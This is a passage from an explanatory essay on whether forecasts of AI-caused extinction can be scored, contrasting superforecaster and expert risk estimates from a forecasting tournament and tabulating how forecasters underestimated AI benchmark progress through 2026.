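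Extinction forecasts are also hard to score because no one would survive a correct one. If ten worlds each faced a real 10 percent risk of extinction, people in nine of them would, on average, survive and could write that the alarmists were wrong. No one in the tenth would be left to record that the extinction had happened. Any record of extinction warnings that people can read will therefore contain only forecasts that did not come true, however good the warnings were. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recalls that before the first atomic test the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere alight. Anyone who bet that it would could never have collected. Hans Bethe had provided better reassurance by calculating that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. No comparable calculation exists for superhuman AI.

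### Do better forecasters worry less?

Since outcomes can't settle these warnings in time, some researchers have studied the forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which, as Hadshar describes, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) spent four months forecasting dangers to humanity. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Because they couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and scored them on that.

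The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. Months of argument with prizes at stake barely brought the two groups closer. Scoring people on how well they predict one another's forecasts rewards them for knowing what others think, so it does not correct a mistake that everyone shares.

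In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that could by then be scored. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, though with so few questions resolved, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. These track records are therefore not a good reason to prefer 0.38 percent to 3 percent.

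In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts for the previous eighteen months by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He found that nearly everyone's forecasts had been too slow.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
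| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

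Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Only the company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that the progress they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts he considered. Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. His own forecast of company revenue may prove too high.

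The misses are not fully independent. Todd traces many of his to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who guessed wrong about that was likely to be wrong on most tests. Forecasters also did better on some shorter-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, while the actual result was 40.7. The survey's forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60 percent, while the result was 72.6, and its forecast for a cybersecurity test was off by 20 points. All three forecasts were too low, which is the direction of error Todd describes.

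Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent, and experts put it at 3 percent. Correcting for the speed of AI progress does not close this gap. Under the formula for conditional warnings, a forecaster who underestimated AI progress should raise P(condition), the chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century. That alone would explain the gap only if the superforecasters had thought superhuman AI about one-eighth as likely as the experts did. If they thought it at least half as likely, most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do, which no benchmark score in Todd's comparison measures.
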